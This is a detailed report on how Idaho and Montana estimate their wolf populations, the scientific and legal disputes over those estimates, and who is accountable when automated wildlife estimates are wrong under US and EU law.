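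The total also stayed steady despite large changes in the estimates for different parts of the state. Between 2019 and 2020, the estimate for the areas where wolves were most likely to live fell from 978 to 548, while the estimate for the middle group of areas rose from 295 to 728. Wolves may have moved, or the intervals for these estimates may be too narrow. Either way, three nearly identical totals are weak evidence that the population was stable.

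### Creel's objections

Scott Creel of Montana State University argues that Idaho broke the model's main rules. The developers of the space-to-event model designed it for cameras in random places that take pictures at fixed times. Creel aimed most of the criticism at a paper by Ausband and colleagues, whose camera design differed from the one behind the statewide estimates:

| What the model assumes | The design Creel examined | The statewide estimates |
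|---|---|---|
| Cameras take pictures at fixed times | Motion-triggered pictures only | A picture every 10 minutes, plus motion-triggered pictures from two seconds of every 30 |
| Cameras are in random places | On roads and trails near known or likely rendezvous sites | Near randomly chosen points in likely rendezvous habitat, but facing trails where possible |
| The area in view is known | 106 square metres assumed for every camera | Measured at each camera |
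| Animals move independently | Wolves travel in packs | Wolves travel in packs |

The statewide design addresses some of the objections, but not the one about trails. Shane Roberts of the state agency acknowledged that pointing cameras at trails is "a violation of a random camera placement model assumption", according to the Idaho Statesman's *How does Idaho count wolves?* (2023). Roberts said wolves travel almost exclusively on roads and game trails, which explains why the agency did it, but also why the practice could cause an overcount. If wolves spend half their time on trails that make up a tenth of the habitat, cameras that cover only trails will record five times the average density, and the estimate for that habitat will be five times too high.

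Creel answered that with truly random camera placement, "99.999%" of the pictures would contain no wolves. In his view, the agency had "bent the assumption so badly that the method broke". The model's developers had warned that it might work better for common animals than for rare ones.

The model also assumes that a camera records every animal in view at the chosen moment, but a motion sensor can miss some animals and reacts late. The state found that wolves had usually been in view for about two seconds before the first picture, so it counted pictures from a two-second window. A one-second window gave a lower estimate. Moving the start of the window by up to 25 seconds made less difference, and every resulting estimate stayed within the published interval for 2019.

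Some of the broken assumptions push the estimate up, but two would make it too low. The state multiplied its densities only by the area of likely rendezvous habitat, about 30% of the survey area, which assumes that wolves are never anywhere else. The model also counts four wolves walking past together as one event. The photographs do not show whether the upward and downward errors cancel out.

The map of rendezvous habitat has another weakness, similar to the one raised against Wisconsin's method. It is based on sites that wolves used between 1996 and 2006. Creel points out that if hunting has since driven wolves out of some of that habitat, the map will not show it. The cameras would detect some of the change, since they would photograph fewer wolves, but the published interval is calculated as if the mapped area were exactly right.

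Ausband and colleagues compared camera estimates for study areas in Idaho with estimates from DNA in wolf droppings. Roberts said the two "closely mirrored" each other in two of three years. Creel looked instead at the change between years. From 2017 to 2018, the genetic estimate fell from 184 wolves to 125, while the camera estimate rose from 153 to 188. The camera estimate was 17% below the genetic one in 2017 and 50% above it in 2018, so the comparison does not show the consistent overcount that critics feared. But an agency that relied on the cameras would have seen growth when the genetic estimates showed a steep decline.

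### Idaho's genetic check

Idaho later developed a different genetic method, which uses wolves that hunters and trappers have killed. Idaho Fish and Game takes DNA from every killed wolf brought in for checking and works out its age. A computer model then estimates how many wolves there must have been to produce the family relationships found among the dead ones.

The reasoning is the same as in capture-recapture, with relatives taking the place of marked animals. Suppose the state has samples from 50 pups and 40 breeding females. If the sample includes the mothers of ten of the 50 pups, the 40 females are probably about a fifth of all the breeding females, so there are about 200. The real model also uses other relationships, and it has to estimate how many wolves do not breed.

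The agency applied the method to its stored samples and compared the results with the camera estimates for 2019–2023. Idaho Fish and Game's *Wolf Population Estimation* (2025), a briefing for the state commission, calls the two sets of figures "statistically equal". Both showed a decline from about 1,500 wolves in 2019 to about 1,150 in 2023.

The agreement between the genetic and camera estimates is the best evidence for Idaho's figures. The genetic method does not use cameras, trails or a habitat map, so none of Creel's objections to the camera estimates applies to it. If the camera estimates were twice the true number, the genetic estimates would have to be equally wrong for some unrelated reason.

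The agreement between the camera and genetic estimates is not conclusive. The camera interval for 2019 runs from 1,175 to 2,040, so a genetic estimate several hundred wolves lower could still have been "statistically equal". The same agency produced both sets of figures and already knew the camera results when it built the genetic method, which was still awaiting peer review when the agency announced it. The genetic method may also be biased, because hunters do not kill wolves at random. If they often kill several members of one pack, the sample will contain too many relatives, and the estimate will be too low unless the model corrects for this.

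Idaho dropped the cameras without accepting the criticism. It said they had been reliable so far but would become less so as the wolf population shrank. In 2023 the commission approved a plan to reduce the population to about 500, measured at the midpoint between the yearly high after pups are born and the low in late winter. That midpoint had averaged 1,270 in 2019–2021. After the reduction, the roughly 150 useful moments each summer would fall to about 60, and the margin of error would grow by about 60% relative to the estimate.

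The change makes the state's monitoring depend on hunting. If hunters and trappers kill fewer wolves, the agency will get fewer samples. If a court or the federal government ended the hunt, the agency would get almost none, just when people would most want to know whether the population was recovering.

### How Montana's model works

Montana's integrated Patch Occupancy Model, or iPOM, begins with people who say they have seen wolves. Each autumn the state asks deer and elk hunters about sightings during the five-week rifle season. As Sells and colleagues explain, the model combines the answers with the agency's own monitoring and with data on habitat to estimate how likely it is that a pack lives in each 600-square-kilometre cell of a map. The rest is the same arithmetic as in Wisconsin, with lone wolves added:

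wolves = (occupied area ÷ territory size) × pack size + lone wolves

The model also predicts territory size and pack size. Montana's wolves occupy roughly 64,000 square kilometres, which would hold about 183 packs if each had 350 square kilometres, or about 156 if each had 410.

The hunters' reports contain many mistakes. Creel notes that in a cell with many hunters but no wolves, the chance that someone will report a wolf is above 95%. The model allows for false reports, using the kind of correction tested in *Determining Occurrence Dynamics when False Positives Occur*. Creel accepts that the basic occupancy model gave reasonable results when researchers compared it with field monitoring from 2007 to 2010, and mainly criticizes the other two steps.

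### The 2026 revision

For 2025, the old version of the model estimated 1,094 wolves, and the new version, iPOM 2.0, estimated 725, with a 95% interval of 618 to 836. The old estimate is 258 wolves above the top of that interval, so the whole interval is far too low if the old estimate is right. If the new estimate is right, the state had been overcounting its wolves by about 50%.

Scott, in *Montana’s New Wolf Estimation Tool Indicates Population Decline*, gives five-year averages that show where the difference came from:

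| Average, 2021–2025 | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packs | 185 | 162 | −12% |
| Wolves per pack, with lone wolves included | 6.00 | 5.05 | −16% |
| Total wolves | 1,110 | 818 | −26% |

If the number of packs had fallen but their size had not changed, the average would have fallen to 972. The decline in the number of packs therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the difference, and the decline in pack size accounts for the rest.

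The estimated number of packs fell mainly because territories are about 60 square kilometres larger in the new version. Estimated pack size changed because the new version includes more of the field staff's pack counts, which are graded good, moderate or poor. The old version used only the good ones. Mott (2026), in *New wolf estimate could reshape Montana’s hunting season*, reports that the agency added the moderate counts because they had begun to show noticeably smaller packs.

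Using less certain counts to improve the estimate could be a mistake, because the observer may have missed some of the pack in a moderate count. But according to Drew, good and moderate counts gave similar pack sizes until about 2018 and diverged only afterwards. If moderate counts always missed wolves, they should have been lower in the earlier years too. The divergence may have arisen because packs have become smaller and staff get good counts mostly of the large ones, which are easier to find. Moderate counts may also have become less accurate. The agency could test this by sending a second team, or a drone with a thermal camera, to count some of the same packs.

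The revision also changed the estimates for past years. The old version showed a stable population of about 1,100, even though the legislature had told the agency in 2021 to reduce it and the state had allowed night hunting and neck snares. The new version shows a steady decline since 2021. People who had argued that the looser rules were doing no harm had relied on a stable trend that the state's researchers no longer find.

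Montana's estimates also shifted when the state adopted iPOM in 2021. Its estimate for 2014 rose by about a fifth, from about 920 wolves to about 1,125, according to Lundquist. The later change of method, the state's second in five years, lowered its figures by about a third.

### The critics and the agency

Creel had identified the pack-size problem before the revision. The old version of the model predicted that packs stayed the same size from 2012 to 2017, while the sizes that staff observed changed by about 25%. One reason is that the model relied on things that change slowly or not at all, such as how rugged the land is. The new version partly supports Creel's criticism, since it estimates that packs have been shrinking since 2013.

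Creel's objection to the territory sizes may be more serious. In a test on 26 packs with GPS collars, the territories averaged 582 square kilometres, while the model's predictions averaged about 380. Dividing the same land by 380 instead of 582 gives 53% more packs. However, neighbouring packs' territories can overlap, so an area may hold more packs than simple division suggests. Montana's earlier model had a separate figure for overlap, which iPOM dropped. An increase of 60 square kilometres would close less than a third of the gap Creel found.

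The model may also count lone wolves twice. A hunter's sighting of one can make a cell look occupied, and the model then counts packs of average size there. It later adds 12.5% to the total to account for lone wolves.

Robert Crabtree, chief scientist at the Yellowstone Ecological Research Center, made the largest claim, arguing in 2023 that iPOM overestimated the number of packs by a factor of 2.5 because its cells are so large that a whole cell can count as occupied when wolves only pass through. Sells and the state agency replied that Crabtree had misread the model. They said it assumes that wolves use a cell only about 20% of the time, and that Crabtree's occupied area was 3.38 times theirs. Crabtree answered that the published method did not describe this step, and that the results came from running the code and data Sells had supplied.

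If Crabtree was right, Montana had about 440 wolves rather than 1,094, fewer than the 450 that the state regards as its minimum. The revision does not confirm this. If the new figure is correct, the old one was about 1.5 times too high. Crabtree called the revision "a great first step".

The number of wolves that people kill offers a rough check. In 2025 hunters and trappers killed 264, the authorities and landowners killed 43 over conflicts with livestock, and poachers killed at least eight. Together that is 315. The table shows what share of the population this would be if each estimate describes the wolves still alive at the end of the year:

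| Wolves left at the end of 2025 | Share killed during the year |
|---|---|
| 1,094 (old version) | 22% |
| 725 (new version) | 30% |
| 440 (Crabtree's correction) | 42% |

Creel cites research in which wolf populations began to shrink when people killed more than 19–29% of them. The deaths are therefore consistent with both the stable population in the old estimate and the decline in the new one, so they cannot be used to tell which estimate is right. Crabtree's figure would mean a very steep decline, which should soon be obvious in the field.

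There is some other evidence of a decline. Hunters and trappers killed 247 wolves in the 2025–26 season, the fewest since 2016, although the rules had become looser. Creel regards a falling kill under looser rules as a sign of fewer wolves, but it could also reflect the weather or less interest among hunters. Chris Morgan, president of the Montana Trappers Association, told Mott that wolf numbers seemed fairly stable in the area where Morgan hunts and traps.

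The agency used to defend iPOM by saying that counting wolves directly was no longer practical and that the model had passed peer review. It cannot yet say that the new version has passed peer review. The new version uses the same type of calculation and the same territory model as the old one, so it may have some of the same faults.

### What happened to the quota

The agency said its forecasts showed that the population would stay above 450 with a quota of 250. In August 2026, the commission chose a quota of 300, with separate limits for different regions (Heath, 2026, *Montana Fish and Wildlife Commission approves lower wolf quota for season*).

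| Season | Quota | Latest state estimate | Quota as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | about 450 | 1,091 | 41% |
| 2026–27, proposed | 250 | 725 | 34% |
| 2026–27, adopted | 300 | 725 | 41% |

The estimate fell by a third, and the commission cut the quota by a third, to 300, so hunters may kill the same share of the wolves as before. Lizzy Pennock, a lawyer for the campaign group WildEarth Guardians, complained that even the proposed quota of 250 was no smaller in proportion to the population. Her criticism applies to the quota the commission adopted, but 250 would have been a smaller share. Whether or not the commissioners meant to keep the share the same, they adjusted the quota to the new estimate without becoming more cautious, even though the revision had shown how uncertain the estimate was.

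The lower quota may also make little difference, since the 247 wolves killed in 2025–26 would have been within either limit. If the old estimate was too high, it allowed far more killing than took place, so it probably did less harm than the gap between 1,094 and 725 suggests. It may have done more harm through the looser hunting methods that the state permitted while its figures showed no decline.

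### The 2025 ruling

The two states' figures also went into a federal decision. In 2021 conservation groups asked the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service to restore protection for wolves in the region. The agency refused in February 2024, finding that wolves in the western United States were neither in danger of extinction nor likely to become so. Its total was about 2,800 wolves, with roughly 1,000 each in Idaho and Montana, so more than two-thirds of the total came from the two disputed models.

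The groups sued, and on 5 August 2025 federal judge Donald Molloy ruled largely in their favour. He wrote that the agency had failed to use the best available science when it "relied on Montana's and Idaho's population estimates without addressing the criticisms", the Daily Montanan reports. An agency must account for uncertainty and answer serious objections, but this one based its conclusions on the estimates even though it had recognised bias in them.

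Scott reports in *Judge Orders Endangered Species Status Review for Gray Wolves in Northern Rockies* that Molloy went further and wrote that the two states' methods "likely overestimate wolf populations". According to the same passage, the older approach of counting only confirmed wolves probably gives figures that are too low. This is a judge's interpretation of a scientific dispute and adds no new measurement. Two important pieces of evidence came after the 2024 decision. Idaho first presented its genetic comparison, which supports the state, in July 2024. Montana released its revision, which supports the critics, two years later.

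The estimates were only one reason for the ruling. Molloy also found that the agency had given too little attention to the wolf's historic range and to illegal killing, and had relied on the states' promises to stop hunting at certain thresholds without considering what would happen if the states broke those promises. It is therefore unclear whether the estimates alone would have been enough to overturn the decision.

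Better figures might not have changed the agency's conclusion either. If Montana had a third fewer wolves, the western total would fall by only about 12%. The agency had already considered a future in which hunting left fewer than 100 wolves in each of the two states, and still found that protection was not justified. A smaller starting population would matter mainly because it could reach that level sooner.

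The ruling did not put wolves back on the endangered list, so those in Idaho and Montana stayed under state control, and Montana said its hunting season would go ahead. It also did not stop either state from using its model. Smalley (2025), in *Court vacates decision to deny protections for wolves in US West*, notes that Molloy cancelled only part of the federal finding. According to Chicago Star Media, nobody had contested the agency's conclusion that wolves in the northern Rockies are no longer a separate population under the law.

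### The appeal

Hunting groups appealed within days, and the federal government, Montana and Utah followed in October 2025. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case in Missoula on 13 October 2026.

Mott (2026), in *Federal appeals court weighs future of wolf protections*, describes the arguments. Emily Polachek, for the government, said Molloy had ignored precedent, used the science selectively and misread the agency's findings. The conservation groups cited Montana's new estimate as an example of how little the government knew about wolf numbers. Kate Chupka Schultz, a lawyer on their side, added that uncertainty grows as populations shrink, which matches Idaho's reason for giving up its cameras. The court also heard the argument that the states have every reason to keep wolf numbers above the level at which the states would lose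 control of managing them.

Montana's revision helps the groups show that the government should have taken the criticism seriously, but not that wolves need federal protection, since even 725 is well above the state's minimum. Much of the hearing was about how much of its former range a species must reoccupy before it counts as recovered, a question no one can answer with a population model.

The judges gave no date for a decision, and news reports up to early December 2026 do not mention one. If the government wins, its 2024 finding will stand and wolves in the northern Rockies will stay off the endangered list. If the groups win, the agency will have to assess western wolves again and answer the criticisms of both states' estimates.

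## Who answers for a wrong estimate

The judge who overturned the federal wolf finding in 2025 sent the question back to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, as the legal news site Mondaq reports. The ruling obliged the agency to think again, but it punished no official and required nothing of the biologists who had built the state models. To answer for an estimate can mean any of four duties:

- explaining how the figure came about and why the agency relied on it;
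- correcting the figure and reconsidering the decision;
- compensating people who lost income or food, or restoring the population that suffered;
- accepting a sanction, such as dismissal, a fine or the loss of a contract.

Explaining a wrong estimate takes knowledge, correcting it takes legal authority, compensating for it takes money, and sanctioning someone fairly requires that they be at fault. One person rarely meets all four conditions. For example, a developer may know why the software mistakes coyotes for wolves but lack the authority to close a hunting season, while the official who has that authority probably could not explain the software.

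### The people in the chain

| | What they can know | What they can control | What they can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Which species and places the training images cover, and how the tests went | The classifier, its documentation and its updates | Hidden flaws and misleading claims of accuracy |
| Vendor | What it promised, and what other customers have complained about | Contract terms, default settings and support | Breaking the contract |
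| Analyst | How the labels behave at this site | The threshold, the sample that people check and any correction | Careless or unrecorded choices |
| Agency scientist | The population model's assumptions and what critics say about them | The choice of model and the content of the briefing | Leaving out known weaknesses |
| Official who decides | The estimate, its interval and the objections in the briefing | The decision, the safety margin and whether to wait | The decision and the reasons for it |
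| Reviewing court | The agency's record and the arguments of both sides | Whether the decision stands | Its reasoning, to a higher court |

Some wildlife estimates rely on software that has no vendor. Google, for example, gives SpeciesNet away under a standard open-source licence that offers no warranty and disclaims liability as far as the law allows, so an agency that downloads it has nobody to sue for a wrong label.

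Blame is hard to divide when several errors combine to produce a wrong estimate. In a hypothetical case, a state has 440 wolves, and its plan allows hunting at 500 or more. Coyotes mislabelled as wolves raise the estimate by 6%, a wrong figure for the area each camera covers raises it by 7%, and an outdated habitat map raises it by 5%. Together these errors raise the estimate to 524, and the season opens. The developer, the analyst and the agency scientist can each truthfully say that their error alone would not have opened it. But correcting any one error would have lowered the estimate to between 490 and 499 and kept the season closed.

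### The case for holding the agency responsible

Perhaps the agency that makes the decision should answer for it, whatever tool it used. Only the agency has the legal power to set the quota or refuse the permit, and to reverse that decision later. It chose the software and could have asked for more checks. The hunters, farmers and conservation groups affected by a decision deal with the agency and have no relationship with the developer. If agencies could blame the software, they would also have a reason to buy the least transparent product on the market.

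The White House Office of Management and Budget governs federal agencies' use of AI through a memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Under the memo, officials keep all the responsibilities that other laws give them.

Officials commonly respond to a wrong estimate by saying that they did not know about the error or that they had no choice. The political theorist Dennis Thompson examines both replies in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). He argues that executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By now any wildlife official should know that classifiers confuse animals that look alike and that population models depend on assumptions. Even if a commission has to set a quota every year, it still has a choice, because it can set a lower one.

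The weakness of this view is that "the agency" may be hundreds of people. Thompson points out that if only the organisation answers, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, regardless of how much each contributed. A fine would also fall on taxpayers, and might come out of the money for next year's survey.

### The case for sharing it with developers

The main alternative is that whoever has control over the error should be responsible for it. A developer who adds better coyote images to the training data fixes the problem for every agency that uses the software, while agencies that rely on extra checking must each pay for their own. The developer also knows things about the training data that no user can find out.

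Research on who is blamed when automated systems fail gives some support to this view. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of such a system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it, wrongly, from the level in another tank. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

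Elish finds a similar pattern in the certification of aircraft autopilots. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency. Research shows that people do badly at such sudden handovers. But the certificate covers only the software, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

If an agency has reviewers check only the images that software labelled "wolf" and then describes its data as verified by experts, the reviewers could take the blame for wolves missed in images they were never shown.

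There is little sign yet that the staff who label photographs or follow tracks are blamed for wrong estimates. Critics of the wolf counts in Idaho, Montana and Wisconsin have mostly blamed the agencies and their models. Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly in the days after a highly publicised accident, and gives the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, as a counterexample. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Errors in wildlife estimates also tend to emerge slowly, which leaves time to find the cause.

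The responsibility a developer keeps should depend on what it tells users. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes an operating manual as how a manufacturer hands control of a machine to its operator. The manual sets out what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the result and accepts responsibility for it. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

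By this reasoning, a developer passes much of the responsibility to the agency by publishing error rates for each species and warning that the software confuses coyotes with wolves, but not by advertising only an overall accuracy of 97%.

Developers can reasonably object to paying for harm caused by a wrong estimate. They cannot know that an agency will run their software in a valley full of coyotes, set a very low threshold and feed the labels into a model that assumes there are no false positives. If a free tool exposed its maker to claims from hunters and conservation groups, the maker would probably withdraw it. It is therefore more reasonable to expect developers to explain and correct their software's errors than to compensate everyone a decision affects. An agency that pays for software can demand more in the contract.

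### Whether anyone answers in a long chain

Matthias takes a more pessimistic view, that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible. He argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that nobody has that control over some machines. One example is a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which ground is safe to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator did not tell it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound learning method, and the vehicle acted on what it had learned after landing. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap and concludes that society must find a new way to deal with the gap, because people will not give up such machines.

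The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while they work, but most wildlife classifiers do not. SpeciesNet stays the same until someone installs a new version, so an agency can test it before relying on it. The British Bat Survey adds new calls to its training data, but only after experts verify them. Wildlife agencies also usually have weeks or months to check an estimate, unlike the operator of a moving vehicle.

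Matthias rejects the reply that users can know a machine's error rate, because a statistic gives no guarantee against any particular error. This objection is fair when a single mistake causes the harm, such as when a ship strikes a whale that the software missed. It is much weaker for a population estimate, because a known error rate is enough to correct a total.

The length of the chain is a more serious problem. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands, meaning that so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Thompson defended personal responsibility, although people often cite the problem as a reason why nobody answers. Thompson rejected blaming either whoever is at the top or the group as a whole, and argued that individuals answer for an outcome if they helped to cause it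 and did not act from excusable ignorance or under compulsion.

In the invented case, the developer, the analyst and the agency scientist all helped cause the hunt, because it would not have opened if any one of them had avoided their error. How much each is to blame depends on what they knew. If the developer had published a warning about coyotes, the analyst should have allowed for it. If critics had told the agency scientist that the habitat map was out of date, the scientist would have less of an excuse than an analyst who received a wrong camera measurement from the manufacturer.

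If each error had been 10%, the estimate would have been 586, and correcting any one of them would still have left it at 532. Each person could then say that the hunt would have opened anyway. Thompson rejects this excuse because everyone could use it, which would mean that nobody caused the hunt, even though it plainly had causes.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) also think that philosophers have been "too quick" to find cases in which no individual is responsible. They distinguish a void, in which none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The invented hunt is a case of fragmented responsibility. The developer answers for the coyotes, the scientist for the map, and the official for opening a season on an estimate only 24 wolves above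 the limit.

Even when everyone involved in a wrong estimate accepts their share of the blame, those shares can seem too small for the harm. Three modest mistakes may lead to the deaths of a hundred wolves, and any sanction that fits a 5% error in a map will seem too light for that result. Thompson accepts that this happens and proposes making named people responsible for finding and fixing weaknesses in the organisation, so that if the same failure recurs, everyone will know who should have prevented it. Thompson acknowledges the irony of adding people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

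These overseers need to be independent and well informed, but Thompson warns that these requirements can conflict. The people who know a state's wolf model best are usually the ones who built it. An agency could appoint an outside statistician and a biologist who has left the agency, and give both access to the data and code.

Having an overseer should not be a reason to stop looking for individual mistakes. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge any of the officials who made the key decisions. Investigators have to identify personal errors to find out which failures came from the way the organisation worked.

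### What US law requires

American law puts nearly all the responsibility on the agency, and mostly enforces the duties to explain and correct. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to use the best scientific data available. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act, also lets courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice.

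Judges review the agency's reasoning, so an agency can win or lose regardless of whether its estimate later proves right. They normally look only at the evidence the agency had when it decided. An agency that ignored a serious criticism of its model usually cannot rescue the decision by doing a better study afterwards.

Judges also generally defer to agencies on scientific questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. Since the court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but they still defer to its findings of fact. A court may therefore decide for itself what "endangered" means while largely accepting the agency's count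 of the animals.

There is a good argument for judges deferring to the agency, since few of them could choose between two occupancy models. But courts defer on the assumption that the agency used its expertise. If no one at the agency examined the assumptions behind an automated estimate, the official who accepted it has a weak claim to deference, and opponents can use the agency's own records to show that the estimate went unexamined.

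The best-data rule also protects people harmed by a low estimate. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon to challenge water limits the government had proposed to protect two endangered fish. The Court said one aim of the rule is to avoid needless economic harm from decisions based on speculation.

An agency cannot always settle doubts in the animals' favour. In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency was wrong to rely on pessimistic assumptions about how many right whales fishing gear kills, because the Endangered Species Act required it to work out what was likely rather than plan for the worst case. The rule on marine mammal deaths can use a deliberately low population estimate because Congress wrote that caution into a separate law.

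The duty to compensate is much weaker. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can send a decision it finds arbitrary back to the agency but cannot award damages, and the government is generally immune from negligence claims over choices that involve policy judgment. The Information Quality Act lets people ask a federal agency to correct figures it has published, but courts have mostly refused to enforce those requests.

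State law governs the wolf quotas in Idaho and Montana, so the Endangered Species Act's rule on data applies to those wolves only when someone asks the federal government to protect them again.

### What EU law requires before an animal may be killed

European law requires more certainty before anyone may kill a strictly protected animal. The leading case, C-674/17, began with permits to hunt seven wolves in Finland's Northern Savonia region in 2016. The Finnish Wildlife Agency argued that legal hunting would reduce poaching, according to the Timber Wolf Information Network. Tapiola, a small conservation group, challenged the permits, and Finland's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the Habitats Directive, the EU's main law on protected species.

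The Finnish court noted that nobody had proved that such hunting reduces poaching enough to benefit wolves overall. It also asked whether other aims could count, such as protecting dogs and making people feel safer. UK Human Rights Blog's *Who’s afraid of the big bad wolf?* (2019) reports that the Advocate General advised the Court of Justice that any exception to the ban on killing must rest on scientific factors.

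The court ruled in October 2019 that a state may allow such a hunt only under strict conditions. The state must set out the hunt's aim clearly and precisely, as Green News' *EU court confirms strict rules to halt killing of endangered species* (2019) reports, and have rigorous scientific evidence that the hunt can achieve it. There must be no satisfactory alternative. The hunt must not harm the species' conservation status, which the state has to assess locally as well as nationally. If the best available data leave doubt about whether the hunt would cause such harm, the state must not allow it.

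Even a perfect wolf count would not have saved the Finnish permits, because the government also lacked evidence that the hunt would reduce poaching. ClientEarth's *EU’s top court upholds the protection of Finnish wolves* (2019), a press release from a group that campaigns through the courts, also emphasised the doubts about Finland's evidence. Finland's court ruled the permits illegal in March 2020, four years after the hunt.

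Suppose a population is estimated at 520 animals, with an interval of 430 to 620, and scientists agree that hunting would harm a population of fewer than 500. An American agency deciding whether the species needs protection could rely on the estimate of 520 if it had no better data and explained how it had handled the uncertainty. A European agency deciding whether to permit a hunt would have to refuse, because the interval leaves a real possibility that the population is too small. The wider the interval, the more often the European rule forbids killing. The rule protects animals much less when the interval is narrow only because the model leaves out classification error.

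Two later judgments by the Court of Justice of the European Union built on the Finnish case. *WWF Österreich and Others* (2024), an Austrian dispute, upheld the strict protection of wolves. The other judgment (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) concerned Spanish wolves that states had more freedom to hunt. The court held that hunting was incompatible with restoring a population in poor condition, and that authorities must take all the most recent scientific data into account. An agency therefore cannot keep using an old estimate just because it prefers the number.

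In 2025 the EU removed wolves from the strictly protected category, so states that change their own laws can now allow hunting without meeting all the conditions of the Finnish case. They must still keep the population in good condition, so the Spanish judgment is the more useful guide for wolves. The Finnish conditions still apply to strictly protected species, such as brown bears and lynx in most of the EU.

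### Whether AI rules cover wildlife estimates

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery and medical devices, and certain uses in eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Wildlife monitoring and setting hunting quotas are not on the list. The European Commission can add new uses within the eight areas, but adding an area for conservation would take new legislation.

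A camera system that identified poachers by their faces could be high-risk under the Act because it would process biometric data about people, but using the same cameras to count wolves would not make them high-risk. The Act lists environmental protection among its aims and requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious harm to the environment, but this duty does not apply to other systems. The Act's main safeguards do not apply to most wildlife estimates, although Ammar and colleagues cite it as a framework that already requires safety, transparency and protection of rights.

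American federal rules leave a little more room for argument. A 2025 OMB memo, which replaced one from 2024, requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. Under the definition quoted in a law firm's alert, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, the software's output must be a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects. FairNow, a company that sells AI compliance software, says the effects that count are those on civil rights, access to services such as housing and credit, human health and safety, critical infrastructure and strategic assets.

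The 2024 OMB memo covered AI that could significantly damage the climate or the environment. The 2025 definition dropped this and does not include harm to wildlife. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises the similarities between the two memos, and Friedler (2026), in a law journal article, reads both as protections for civil rights. Friedler's reading fairly describes what the memos do for people, but the environmental change matters a great deal to anyone worried about a wrong whale count.

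A subsistence hunter who loses food because of a low estimate might argue that the effect on human health brings the software under the rules. The agency would have several replies:

- Experts checked the labels, so the software was not the principal basis for the decision.
- The survey was applied research, which the memo mostly exempts.
- The error came from a conventional statistical model, which may not count as AI at all.

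The memo binds only federal agencies, so state agencies don't need any of these arguments. It doesn't cover the wolf quotas in Idaho and Montana.

As Brookings explains, if a use did count as high-impact, the agency would have to test the software before using it, assess its effects, monitor its performance and give people a real opportunity to intervene. It would also have to list the use individually in its public inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many uses of ordinary commercial software without describing each one, so an inventory may not show which program counted which animals.

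OMB encourages agencies that buy software to record its known limitations and the origin of its training data, test it in real conditions, and make sure the vendor has not trained it on the test data. These steps protect well against most of the recognition errors that wildlife researchers have found, but agencies need to follow them only "where practicable".

Each federal agency must also have a chief AI officer, who keeps the inventory and oversees the risks. The same officer must also promote the use of AI, and the government describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", according to the consultancy ML Strategies. This makes them less independent than Thompson wants an overseer to be.

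### The 2026 proposals

Conservation researchers have begun to write their own rules, and Ammar and colleagues offer the most practical set for estimates that feed into decisions. They want developers to document each model's design, training data and version, and agencies to treat what the software detected and how much evidence justifies action as separate questions. They also want auditors to have meaningful access even where the developer does not publish everything. For devices that process recordings in the field and discard most of them, they ask for a minimum log and a note of what the device discarded.

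They also divide the work. Researchers validate and document the models, government agencies handle compliance and audits, policymakers set thresholds, funders attach conditions to grants, and journals insist on proper reporting. This partly addresses the problem of many hands, but it does not say which person in an agency must answer for a wrong figure.

*Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* (2026) focuses more on people than on the accuracy of counts, which is not the main subject of any of its seven principles. These are to recognise social impacts, use AI only where it is necessary and proportionate, evaluate its effects on people, seek meaningful consent, be transparent and accountable, respect rights and vulnerabilities, and protect privacy and data. They would help a village whose residents appear in camera-trap images without their consent.

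In *Human-centric skills are essential for the responsible and rigorous application of AI*, Kendall-Bar, Payne and colleagues draw on a workshop of 35 specialists. They argue that many ecologists lack the training to judge how a model reached its answer, and that universities reward building new models more than the slow work of documenting old ones. They recommend training, mentoring, better visualisations, and shared data and code.

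| | Main demand | Who would act on it | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
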